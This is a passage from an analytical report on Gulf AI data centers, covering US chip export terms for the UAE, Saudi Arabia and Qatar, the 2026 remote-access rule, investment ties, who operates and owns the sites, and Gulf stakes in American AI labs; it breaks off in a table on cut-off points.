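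The construction record supports him only in part. If the first 200 MW start in December 2026, about 18 months after the land was cleared, that would be quick. But the Ajman site, in the same country, is more than a year late. Bloch listed suitable buildings, sufficient power and skilled people, along with chips, as constraints on the UAE, and a G42 executive told Semafor that the war with Iran was deterring skilled workers. EnterpriseAM also reports supply-chain delays, some caused by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A ready power connection does not shorten any of these delays.

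Two other things reduce the advantage for American tenants. The UAE does not yet let companies sign their own contracts with wind or solar farms, so a cloud company that has promised its investors clean energy has few ways to buy it there. In November 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. He gave no rate, but a tax of 1 percent of the construction cost would be $379 million, more than a year's savings from electricity that is three cents cheaper.

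The UAE's speed also depends on how much it has already built. The first 200 MW can draw on the existing grid, and the first gigawatt can rely on a solar plant and a gas plant that are already financed. A tenant who signed up today for the third or fourth gigawatt would have to wait for power plants that nobody has ordered yet, much as a developer in Virginia or Texas would.

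## Reading the American export terms

A Gulf data center with a finished building and its own power plant still needs chips, and the US government decides whether it gets them. Washington can grant permission through a license for a particular buyer or through a regulation like the one that gave the UAE its license-free status in July 2026. Press releases call both "approvals".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, publishes its regulations in full but keeps individual licenses confidential. An outsider can therefore read the Emirati terms in the original but has to piece together the Saudi and Qatari ones from official statements and press reports. The same five questions work for all of them:

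1. Whom does the permission name? Check the company that will receive the chips and everyone who will use them.
2. Which items does it cover, and how many?
3. What conditions come with it? Keep those in the legal text apart from promises that the two sides made elsewhere.
4. When does it end?
5. Who can revoke it, and how quickly?

Most mistakes come from answering only the second question, because headlines usually give the number of chips and little else.

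### The Diffusion Rule and its long withdrawal

The Biden administration's three-tier rule of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, put controls on advanced chips and the weights of certain closed AI models, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the aims as avoiding moving the technology offshore and making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The Gulf monarchies were in the middle tier, which had a cap on chips.

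In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS objected to the burden on industry and the friction with "second tier" trading partners, according to *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. But BIS did not repeal the rule at that point, and the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, the regulations required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforced this only for certain groups of countries. Anyone who read the regulations without the enforcement guidance would have misjudged where BIS enforced the requirement.

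Country Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and A:5 covers close partners. BIS applied the chip license requirement to D:4 and D:5 and waived it for A:5. The UAE was in D:4 until July 2026, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar still are.

### The UAE: a promotion with a list attached

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a US rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on July 10, 2026. It moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which also includes many European countries, South Korea and India. For most goods, this was a clear upgrade. Approved Emirati recipients can now get certain military items, satellites and equipment for oil production or civil nuclear power under a standing exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

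Moving the UAE to A:5 would by itself have ended the license requirement on AI chips for every buyer in the country, so BIS wrote the UAE back into the requirement by name. A chip can go there without a license only if the company that finally receives it and every end user are listed in Supplement No. 8 of the regulations. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that exporters must check all of these parties, not just the purchaser.

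The list begins with the UAE's government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces, which can receive advanced chips with no cap and no end date. This permission does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, so ADNOC cannot use a ministry's approval to import chips. ADNOC can presumably still rent computing from G42, since a customer who rents computing does not receive the chips.

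Eight American companies are on the list with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They have no cap or end date either, and they can use STA to bring in security equipment such as thermal cameras for their data centers. American companies outside the eight, such as Anthropic, must apply. So must Emirati companies such as the telecom operator du and the AI company Aleria, both of which have announced Nvidia clusters. The Secretary of Commerce decides on an application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

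G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have a weaker version of this status, which lets them receive chips but not use STA and ends on April 6, 2027. In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS wrote that the two must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could refer to where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it, and these tests can give different answers for the same company. G42 plans to have mostly American investors, according to people quoted in *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. If Sheikh Tahnoon kept control through special voting rights, G42 would pass a test of ownership but might fail one of control.

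The binding part of the rule is stricter than the explanation. Under a note to the list, the authorization for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". The note does not mention becoming a US company, so read literally, it means G42 needs a new decision from Washington even if it has moved its headquarters and sold most of its shares to Americans. Morgan Lewis gives the expiry as 270 days after April 6, which would fall in January 2028, but April 6 is already the 270th day after the rule took effect.

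Most of the chips for the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE would arrive after the deadline. OpenAI and Oracle could keep importing, but a shipment would need a license again if G42 or Core42 were the recipient or one of the users. A lapse would not require G42 to return chips it already has.

BIS has said only that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company. This statement is in the explanation of the regulation, not in the regulation itself, so every MGX shipment still needs its own license, and BIS could change its position without amending the regulation.

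The arrangement is easy to revoke. The 2018 law behind American export controls exempts such rules from public notice and comment, and this one took effect the day BIS announced it. A later Commerce Secretary could remove a name from the list, or the UAE from A:5, just as fast. Separate controls on weapons uses and blacklisted users continue to apply to everyone on the list.

### Humain's license

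The main public document on Saudi Arabia's permission is the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* of November 2025, which is a few paragraphs long. It requires Humain and G42 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for their chips, up to 35,000 each. BIS is to check on them continuously.

The wording that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" shows that the conditions were still under discussion. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, people who spoke to Bloomberg said the broader agreements with the two governments include terms against passing technology to hostile states, but would not describe the security conditions on the chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the conditions on his own company's Emirati licenses "very strict". Such conditions usually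 cover physical security and the screening of staff and customers, but it is a guess that Humain's do.

The Commerce Department did not publish an end date either. American export licenses normally run for four years, which would take Humain's to late 2029, but BIS can suspend or revoke any license without notice. Humain is therefore less secure than OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, but more secure than G42 in one respect, because it doesn't seem to face a deadline in April. Humain is also limited to 35,000 chips. The xAI project would need separate permission for any chips beyond those, since xAI's license-free status applies only in the UAE.

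### Qatar's approval

Qatar's permission covers far more chips, 300,000, but it is the least settled legally because the Commerce Department announced only an agreement to authorize them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal is worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to a third of the chips may go to QAI, which according to Middle East Eye is a subsidiary of Qatar's $524 billion sovereign wealth fund. The rest are for American companies' data centers.

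That division resembles the Emirati one, with most of the chips going to American companies. If those companies don't come, Qatar cannot simply claim their share. Its real entitlement is closer to 100,000 chips, and it depends on QAI getting licenses. Press reports also differ on whether the Americans will own the sites or only operate them, which would affect who could shut down the machines.

| | UAE, July 2026 | Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Qatar, November 2026 |
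|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Government agencies, eight US companies, G42 and Core42 | Humain | QAI and American companies' data centers |
| Items | Advanced chips, no cap; STA goods for all but G42 and Core42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Up to 300,000 advanced chips |
| Conditions | Every end user on the list | Security and reporting, details secret | No details reported |
| End | April 6, 2027 for G42 and Core42; none for the others | Not public | 2028 |
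| Revocation | BIS, by a new rule, without public comment | BIS, without notice | Commerce can withhold or revoke licenses |

### Investment in return

The Gulf states pay for chip access partly with investment in the United States. The clearest official text on this is BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the press release for the July rule, which records that the UAE reaffirmed its commitment "to make matching investments in U.S. AI digital infrastructure buildout". The rule contains no such condition. If the UAE stopped investing, G42 or OpenAI would not break the rule by importing more chips, but Washington would have a reason to change the rule.

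The United States tied chip exports to investment before the July rule. In October 2025, it approved exports worth several billion dollars under an agreement that tied chip shipments to matching Emirati investment, according to The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*, which draws on Bloomberg. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Washington meant to reserve large exports for allies that offered strict security guarantees and invested in American AI, according to AzerNEWS's *Qatar and Israel set to receive half a million AI chips*.

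It is difficult to check whether the UAE is keeping its side of the agreement because the July release gives no ratio or schedule. A dollar-for-dollar match for Stargate UAE would be about $38 billion on Epoch AI's cost estimate, and about $190 billion for all five gigawatts at the same price. The UAE has promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, but that covers much more than AI. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2025) lists chip factories, advanced manufacturing and critical minerals among the country's investments. The useful comparison is therefore between Emirati investment in named American data centers and the capacity that opens in Abu Dhabi.

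The public texts for Saudi Arabia and Qatar are vaguer still. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) reports that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised Saudi Arabia's investment promise from $600 billion to $1 trillion on the same visit to Washington that ended with Humain's license. The Commerce Department's statement does not make the license depend on that money. Arab News reported that Qatar signed an AI partnership with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that is meant to "encourage reciprocal investments", with no sums or timetable.

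### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A permission can stay in force while the rules around it change, as happened on November 16, 2026, when BIS issued a rule on "remote access". BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export limits through data centers in third countries. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent time on them elsewhere. BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export, because nothing is shipped to the customer.

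Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies from China or another D:5 country more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will have the computing power of 253,000 H100s. Renting 0.3 percent of that to Chinese companies would exceed the limit.

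The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data center starts selling computing to Chinese companies above the limit, the owner or operator must get authorization for the change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sites that already sell that much have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule's November 19 start, to get a license. The only notable exception is for systems that rank or recommend products and content. American operators are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

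An operator in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh must therefore know who owns its customers, and sometimes whom those customers work for. Renting chips to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one can count as serving the Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if a data center can't or won't supply this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. BIS can also tell a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular destination, so Washington can hold up one Gulf site without changing the rules for a whole country.

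The July arrangement for the UAE still exempts listed recipients from the license requirement for chips going to the country, but the limit on Chinese customers also applies to them. BIS imposed a new license requirement on Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk there that chips will reach forbidden users.

Courts may not uphold all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over rented computing but that Congress has not passed. BIS also described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Someone asking who can revoke a Gulf permission should therefore include the White House and the Treasury as well as the Commerce Department.

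A search for "AI" can miss these documents because BIS now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead, though the chips are the same. BIS has also made this change in the copy of the July release on its website.

### A threatened tax

Four days after the remote-access rule came out, President Trump threatened to tax American companies' data centers abroad. Business Today's *'Tremendous tax'* reported that he did not say how he would enforce the tax or whether it would cover existing sites. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reported that he said he had not yet told his own officials. His stated reason was that China would otherwise take all the data centers.

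Such a tax would fall on the eight American companies that his administration had just exempted from license requirements in the UAE. Three days after the threat, the Commerce Department announced the Qatari approval, which set aside two thirds of the chips for American companies' sites there. The two policies are hard to reconcile, and the approval is better evidence of what the administration is doing, because the department negotiated it with another government. A new tax on companies would normally need an act of Congress. Still, a company choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi has to allow for the risk, and the threat alone may delay a contract.

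Domestic politics is a reason to take the threat of a tax on foreign sites seriously. According to AP, anger over data centers and electricity prices helped elect Democrats in the November midterms who had promised to restrain the industry. Trump has responded by urging American towns to accept data centers and demand money from the developers. A tax on foreign sites would add to the pressure to build in the United States.

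### Congress and the World Liberty stake

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and The National expects closer scrutiny of chip exports to follow. A new law tightening the Gulf terms would probably need enough Republican votes to override a veto. Committees can summon officials and demand documents without a veto-proof majority. Some Republicans, including John Moolenaar of the House China committee, have also pressed for safeguards.

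The UAE is the most likely target because of a private investment. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump's financial disclosures list $263 million in 2025 income from the sale, according to Hindustan Times. Tahnoon controls G42, which later received the 35,000-chip license and the license-free status.

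Democrats call this a major conflict of interest. At a hearing on July 14, 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California told Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, that it looked as if it "could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Kessler answered that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family or World Liberty executives, and called the change one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House denies any conflict of interest. An American official said the change was made because the UAE had proved a reliable ally by fighting beside the United States against Iran.

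The public record does not settle the dispute. Emirati officials were already lobbying for chips under Biden, before the investment, and Saudi Arabia got the same number as the UAE on the same day in November 2025, so the stake is a poor explanation for the Gulf approvals as a whole. But only the UAE has reached A:5, and its fighting in the war and its payment to the president's family both came before that decision. Kessler's denial covers only his own conversations. Even if no one acted improperly, the stake gives a hostile Congress or a later president a ready reason to reopen the UAE's terms, a weakness that Saudi Arabia and Qatar do not share.

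### Locking in American technology or letting it leak

Supporters of loose terms argue that such terms tie the Gulf to American suppliers for years. Engineers learn Nvidia's software, builders design the cooling around its racks, and ministries sign long contracts with American cloud companies, so a later change to Huawei would be slow and expensive. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy". New Lines Institute (2026) adds that the ten-year investment framework with the UAE can build America's own AI capacity. The policy has already won concessions. G42 promised to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Humain has publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment.

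Critics raise two worries that need separate evidence. One is that computing power leaves the United States for a place that American law reaches less easily. How serious this is depends on what limits American construction. If chips are scarce, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer in Texas, but if power connections are scarce, that chip might otherwise have sat in a warehouse. BIS wrote that the July rule would not compromise construction at home, but the text includes no calculation to support that.

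The other worry is that China benefits, either because someone smuggles chips out or because a Chinese company uses them in the Gulf. Some Trump administration officials feared that Gulf computing could help China's military, according to NDTV Profit. G42's earlier dealings with Huawei make this risk more than theoretical. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objects more narrowly that the UAE's help against Iran does not prove that it can "keep a data center secure".

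The largest smuggling dispute of late 2026 concerns Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and does not involve a Gulf state. The Treasury and other agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of companies suspected of smuggling technology to China. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has demanded to know why the Commerce Department did not act after a classified warning in May. The case matters to the Gulf because the Saudi and Qatari terms rely heavily on monitoring by BIS, and the dispute casts doubt on whether BIS enforces the conditions it sets.

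Smuggling is probably a smaller risk than remote use at the big Gulf sites. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs more than a ton and depends on the building's liquid cooling, so inspectors could notice if racks went missing. Counting machines doesn't reveal remote use, so customer records matter more for detecting it. How much a leak would matter also depends on what the United States sells to China. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licenses for Nvidia's older H200 chips to China case by case, so a leak from the Gulf would help China most if it involved the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations, which the Gulf states are buying.

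The safeguards against leaks can weaken the lock-in. A nine-month permission, or a license that BIS can revoke without notice, gives the buyer a reason to keep a second supplier as an option. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable American policy is both a risk for the Gulf and "a tremendous opportunity", since companies are looking for stable places to put their data. Looser terms would give the Gulf states less reason to seek other suppliers, but Washington would have fewer ways to respond if chips or computing power reached China.

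## Finding who runs the data centers and who owns the companies

US export terms determine which companies may receive chips. But the company that receives them might not operate them or own the data center that houses them, and the operator might rent them to someone else. Announcements usually call all of these companies "partners".

A data center involves four roles. The operator runs the computers, and the tenant rents them. The landowner holds the site, and in the Gulf the landowner is usually the state or a company close to it. The building owner pays for the halls, cooling and power connection and charges rent. One company can hold several of these roles, and a large site may have many tenants.

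| Role | Stop the service | See the data | Set prices | Choose customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Slowly, by ending a lease; a state can also withhold permits or power | No, unless it is also the government and orders someone to hand data over | Ground rent | Only when it grants the site |
| Building owner | Yes, by cutting power or cooling to a whole hall | Not without access to the machines | Rent for space and power | Picks the operator, seldom the users |
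| Operator | Yes, for one customer or all of them, even from abroad | Often, unless the tenant has locked it out | Price of computing | Yes, within the export rules |
| Tenant | Only to its own users | Its own users' data | Price of its own product | Its own users |

The operator matters most from day to day because it can act against one customer without affecting the others. A landlord who cuts the power stops everyone, including its own government's ministries, and loses the rent. Whoever controls a data center can also in theory see what runs inside it, as Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM. Newer Nvidia chips have a protected mode meant to prevent this, so it helps to know whether a tenant uses it.

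Governments can claim authority over a site through these companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two grounds for such claims in international law. A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they work. Both the UAE and the United States can therefore claim authority over an Oracle data hall in Abu Dhabi. The United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data they store abroad. A legal claim is weaker than control, since a government may still need the company's cooperation or the host country's consent. Emirati police, for example, can enter the building but can't make Oracle's engineers in Texas keep the software running.

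### Who does what at the Gulf sites

SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the partners' joint press release, says G42 will build the first gigawatt and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports that G42 also pays for the construction. That makes G42 the likely owner of the building, while the land presumably belongs to the emirate or one of its companies. The phrase "operated by OpenAI and Oracle" combines two jobs. Oracle is a cloud company and OpenAI mainly a user of clouds, so Oracle probably runs the machines, while OpenAI runs its models on them and is the main tenant. If so, either company could stop ChatGPT in Abu Dhabi, but only Oracle could turn off the computers it runs on.

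In the same press release, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, called the project "sovereign infrastructure" that would let every Emirati government agency connect its data to leading AI models. The state gets the location, the rent and a say over power and permits, but two American companies decide who uses the machines.

Amazon's cloud sites in the UAE and Bahrain are simpler cases, because Amazon runs them itself and its customers are thousands of businesses and public bodies. What those customers can expect when something goes wrong depends on their contracts with Amazon. In September 2026 Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its damaged Emirati zones, EnterpriseAM reported. Customers that had paid for a second copy elsewhere still have their data.

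Microsoft runs its Azure cloud in the UAE under its own export licenses. Its investment in G42 also covered joint work on Azure, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Microsoft is therefore both a supplier to G42 and a part owner of it, and it may be a tenant wherever a G42 company owns the building. An announcement that names Microsoft could refer to any of these roles, so an analyst has to check them site by site.

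In Humain's 500 MW project with xAI, xAI is the tenant and Humain probably owns the building, but it is unclear who will operate the computers. xAI runs its own in Tennessee and may want to do the same here, in which case the Saudi side would supply the land, power and building. Observer listed Amazon's cloud division among the companies working with Humain on AI infrastructure across the kingdom, but did not specify who would own, operate or rent the sites. If Amazon runs a Saudi site as it runs its Emirati ones, Humain will have little say over prices or customers there. At Oxagon, Nebius would rent from Humain and act as operator for its own customers, so a Saudi ministry buying computing there might have a contract with Nebius, which would have a separate contract with Humain.

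These roles leave out the owner of the chips, who can be the operator, the tenant or an outside investor. The name on the export license is usually the best clue to who the owner is.

### Counting operators across 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues studied how often foreign companies run data centers outside the United States. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool the same standard question about each of 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects publish their chip counts, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

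| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these are large and account for nearly half of the total value. Projects run by Chinese companies account for 5 percent of the value, but most of that is inside China, where the companies are domestic operators. Their projects outside China account for about 1 percent of the total. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share at about 53 percent of the value, but they add the American and Chinese figures and so count Chinese sites in China as foreign. Without those sites, the table supports a figure closer to 49 percent.

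The largest weakness is that some projects have no identified operator. The American share of value is 48 percent if Americans run none of these projects and 84 percent if they run all of them. The domestic share could likewise be anywhere from 11 to 47 percent. Among projects with known operators, the American share of value is 75 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that their 48 percent figure may be too low.

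That inference assumes the missing operators resemble the known ones. They may not, because the researchers began with a list of well-known cloud companies, most of them American or Chinese, and a local telecom company running a ministry's servers is easier to miss. However, the gap is smaller for AI projects, at 25 percent, and the American share of the identified value there is also about 75 percent. The safest conclusion is that American operators run at least half of foreign AI data centers by value, and probably more. For all data centers, the data support only "about half or more."

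Another limit for the Gulf is that the review stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before Humain existed or Stargate UAE was announced. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators, and the Americans had the larger share in most of the five. Adding Stargate UAE alone, at Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion and counted as American-run, would raise the American share of value from 48 to about 53 percent.

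### What the CNAS index counts as sovereign

In April 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an index of "sovereign AI" projects, meaning government-backed efforts to build AI capacity at home. The first edition had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's three authors. By August the index had 184 projects in 67 countries.

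CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it passes three tests. The government must back the project with both a document, such as a contract or a law, and a real contribution, such as money, land or tax credits. The project must treat AI capacity as a strategic asset. It must also be substantial, with at least $2 million of public money for infrastructure where the budget is known, or $250,000 for models and data. The computers must be in the country, or in the region for shared programs. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as ordinary government purchases of commercial AI services.

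None of these tests concerns who runs the machines. The index lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, an operational system of more than 4,000 Nvidia chips that serves the emirate's government. A government department owns it, Core42 and G42 provide the underlying infrastructure, and Oracle operates it. Richardson and colleagues would list it as American-run. Nvidia stresses that sensitive government data will not leave the emirate, but an American court could still order Oracle to produce it. Oracle might resist, and encryption might prevent it from providing readable data, so the Abu Dhabi government needs to know who holds the keys.

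The Gulf does very well in the index when measured by money. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the UAE and Japan together have nearly two thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment, and the Middle East and East Asia have more than 80 percent. These totals combine announced plans with money already spent, so they belong mostly in an "announced" column. Budgets can also cover much more than computing. The Abu Dhabi cloud's entry lists a budget of $3.54 billion, but 4,000 chips and their buildings would cost about $300 million at Epoch's estimate for Stargate UAE. The rest presumably pays for software, staff and digital services across the government.

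More than three fifths of the projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those include an American company, so at least half of all projects have an American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August. This is weak evidence of growing independence, because CNAS counts chip suppliers as partners and doubts that any computing project outside China could do without American technology in the near term. Some of the 37 percent are models or datasets that may have no foreign partner, but the data centers among them probably have foreign suppliers whose names nobody published.

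CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) advises Washington to accept that no country will depend fully on American technology and to become the preferred partner instead. Shreya Joshi of the Carnegie Endowment takes a compatible view in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026), based on the cases of India and the UAE. She writes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not simply depend on the United States or China.

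### Gulf shares in American AI companies

Gulf investors also own parts of the companies that supply them. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and xAI. It co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and joined the $65 billion round that followed, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. EnterpriseAM names the Qatar Investment Authority and investment vehicles linked to Mubadala among Anthropic's other investors. Saudi Arabia's Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February. After xAI merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, that holding was due to become SpaceX shares, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

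These reports are easy to misread. A fund that "took part in" a $65 billion round may have supplied $1 billion of it. People also count talks as payments. In October, UAE funds discussed investing as much as $10 billion in OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). The following month, MGX joined a first installment of $11 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, but MGX's share is not public.

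An American company going public must name the shareholders who own more than 5 percent of it. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, only Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were above that threshold, with about 14.7 and 13.7 percent after the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. So no Gulf fund held more than 5 percent, but a smaller stake could still be very large. At $1.4 trillion, the valuation at the top of the price range Anthropic first offered, 5 percent of the company is worth $70 billion, more than the nearly $50 billion MGX raised for its whole AI fund in 2026.

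A holding below 5 percent gives its owner a share of the gains and, if the shares have votes, a small share of the votes. It does not by itself bring a board seat or a veto, and at Anthropic even a larger holding would not. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for the listing, the founders' company gets a single share with 50.1 percent of the general votes. A separate trust elects most of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that each founder's 3.2 percent of the ordinary shares carries 1.6 percent of the votes, and a Gulf fund with the same holding would get the same share of the votes.

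Contracts can give an investor more influence than its percentage stake suggests. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found from papers attached to the IPO filing that Google can tie $30 billion of its promised funding to revenue targets. A Gulf fund could also have negotiated conditions, such as early access to financial information. The Gulf funds' terms are not public, so a small stake is weak evidence of influence but does not rule it out.

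### Whether American labs need Gulf money

In the funding round that closed in March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, so all other investors, including any from the Gulf, supplied at most $12 billion. Some commentary treats the American labs as dependent on Gulf capital, and these public figures can be used to test that claim for OpenAI.

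OpenAI later set out to raise another $15 billion to $20 billion. If Gulf funds had provided all of that $12 billion and the full $10 billion they discussed in October, they would have supplied $22 billion of the year's $142 billion, or about 15 percent. The real share is almost certainly much lower, since other investors joined both rounds.

The argument that OpenAI depends on Gulf money is stronger for the latest round alone. OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion, but investors had become more cautious, and it had put off its stock market listing, which would have been another source of cash. Ten billion dollars from the UAE would be half or more of the reduced target. Gulf funds may therefore affect how quickly OpenAI fills a round and at what price. If they refused, OpenAI would probably have to accept a lower valuation or delay some spending, which would hurt the company but not come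 close to shutting it down.

Anthropic looks less exposed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed to go public. The size of the Gulf contribution is unknown, but for comparison, Singapore's sovereign fund GIC reportedly invested $4.5 billion, about 3 percent of the total. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the same filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic will need more capital, but it can now raise it from anyone who buys shares.

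xAI relied on Gulf money more than the other two, at least for a time. Humain's $3 billion was 15 percent of a $20 billion round, and the investor was also preparing to build the company a data center. The merger reduced that weight. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it went public, nearly 30 times what Humain had put in.

The investors also have their own reasons to stay flexible. MGX raised much of its money from outside investors, which Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, notes was a first for the emirate. MGX's board discussed selling some holdings in October to return cash to those investors. A fund that owes its backers a profit cannot easily sell at a loss or pass up a good deal to serve Emirati foreign policy. The Abu Dhabi government could still pressure MGX, since Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it and also controls G42.

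### Emirati computers in New York and Minneapolis

Core42 also runs computers in the United States. It is expanding its Lake Mariner site near Buffalo, New York, from 18 to 60 MW. Core42's press release describes the expansion as done, but EnterpriseAM reported in October that it was still under way, so a careful count would list only the original 18 MW as "powered on". In May 2026 Core42 signed a 20 MW lease in Minneapolis, and it lists further sites in Texas and California.

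Part of the money is borrowed. HSBC arranged credit facilities of $240 million and $310 million for Core42's American and European sites, according to Khaleej Times' *Core42 Raises $550 million from HSBC to scale global AI infrastructure* (2026). The combined $550 million would buy chips for about 46 MW at the $12 million per megawatt that Humain's lenders are paying.

These sites reverse the roles in Abu Dhabi. In Minneapolis the Emirati company rents the building and operates the computers, and its customers may be American. The chips stay in the United States, so they need no export license and are far from Iranian missiles. The sites also help the UAE show that it is investing in American AI, and they may help G42 argue that it is becoming a US company, under whatever definition BIS adopts.

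The UAE gains less control from Core42's computing capacity in New York and Minneapolis than the United States gains from Oracle's role in Abu Dhabi. Emirati law can claim authority over Core42 as a national company, but American courts and police have direct power over the buildings, and Washington can restrict a foreign owner's business on its soil. An analyst measuring the UAE's computing power should therefore count the American capacity separately from the capacity in Abu Dhabi, because a serious dispute with Washington could cut the UAE off from both the American sites and the next shipment of chips.

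## Checking whether access to AI models can be cut off

A data center's operator, its equipment suppliers and the model's maker can each interrupt an AI service, and their governments can order them to. A host state needs to know how quickly each interruption would take effect and what would still work afterwards.

| Cut-off point | Who decides | How fast it acts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
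| New chips | The US government, through licenses | At the next shipment | Every chip already installed |
| Spare parts | The US government and the manufacturer | Over months, as parts fail | Whatever has not yet broken |
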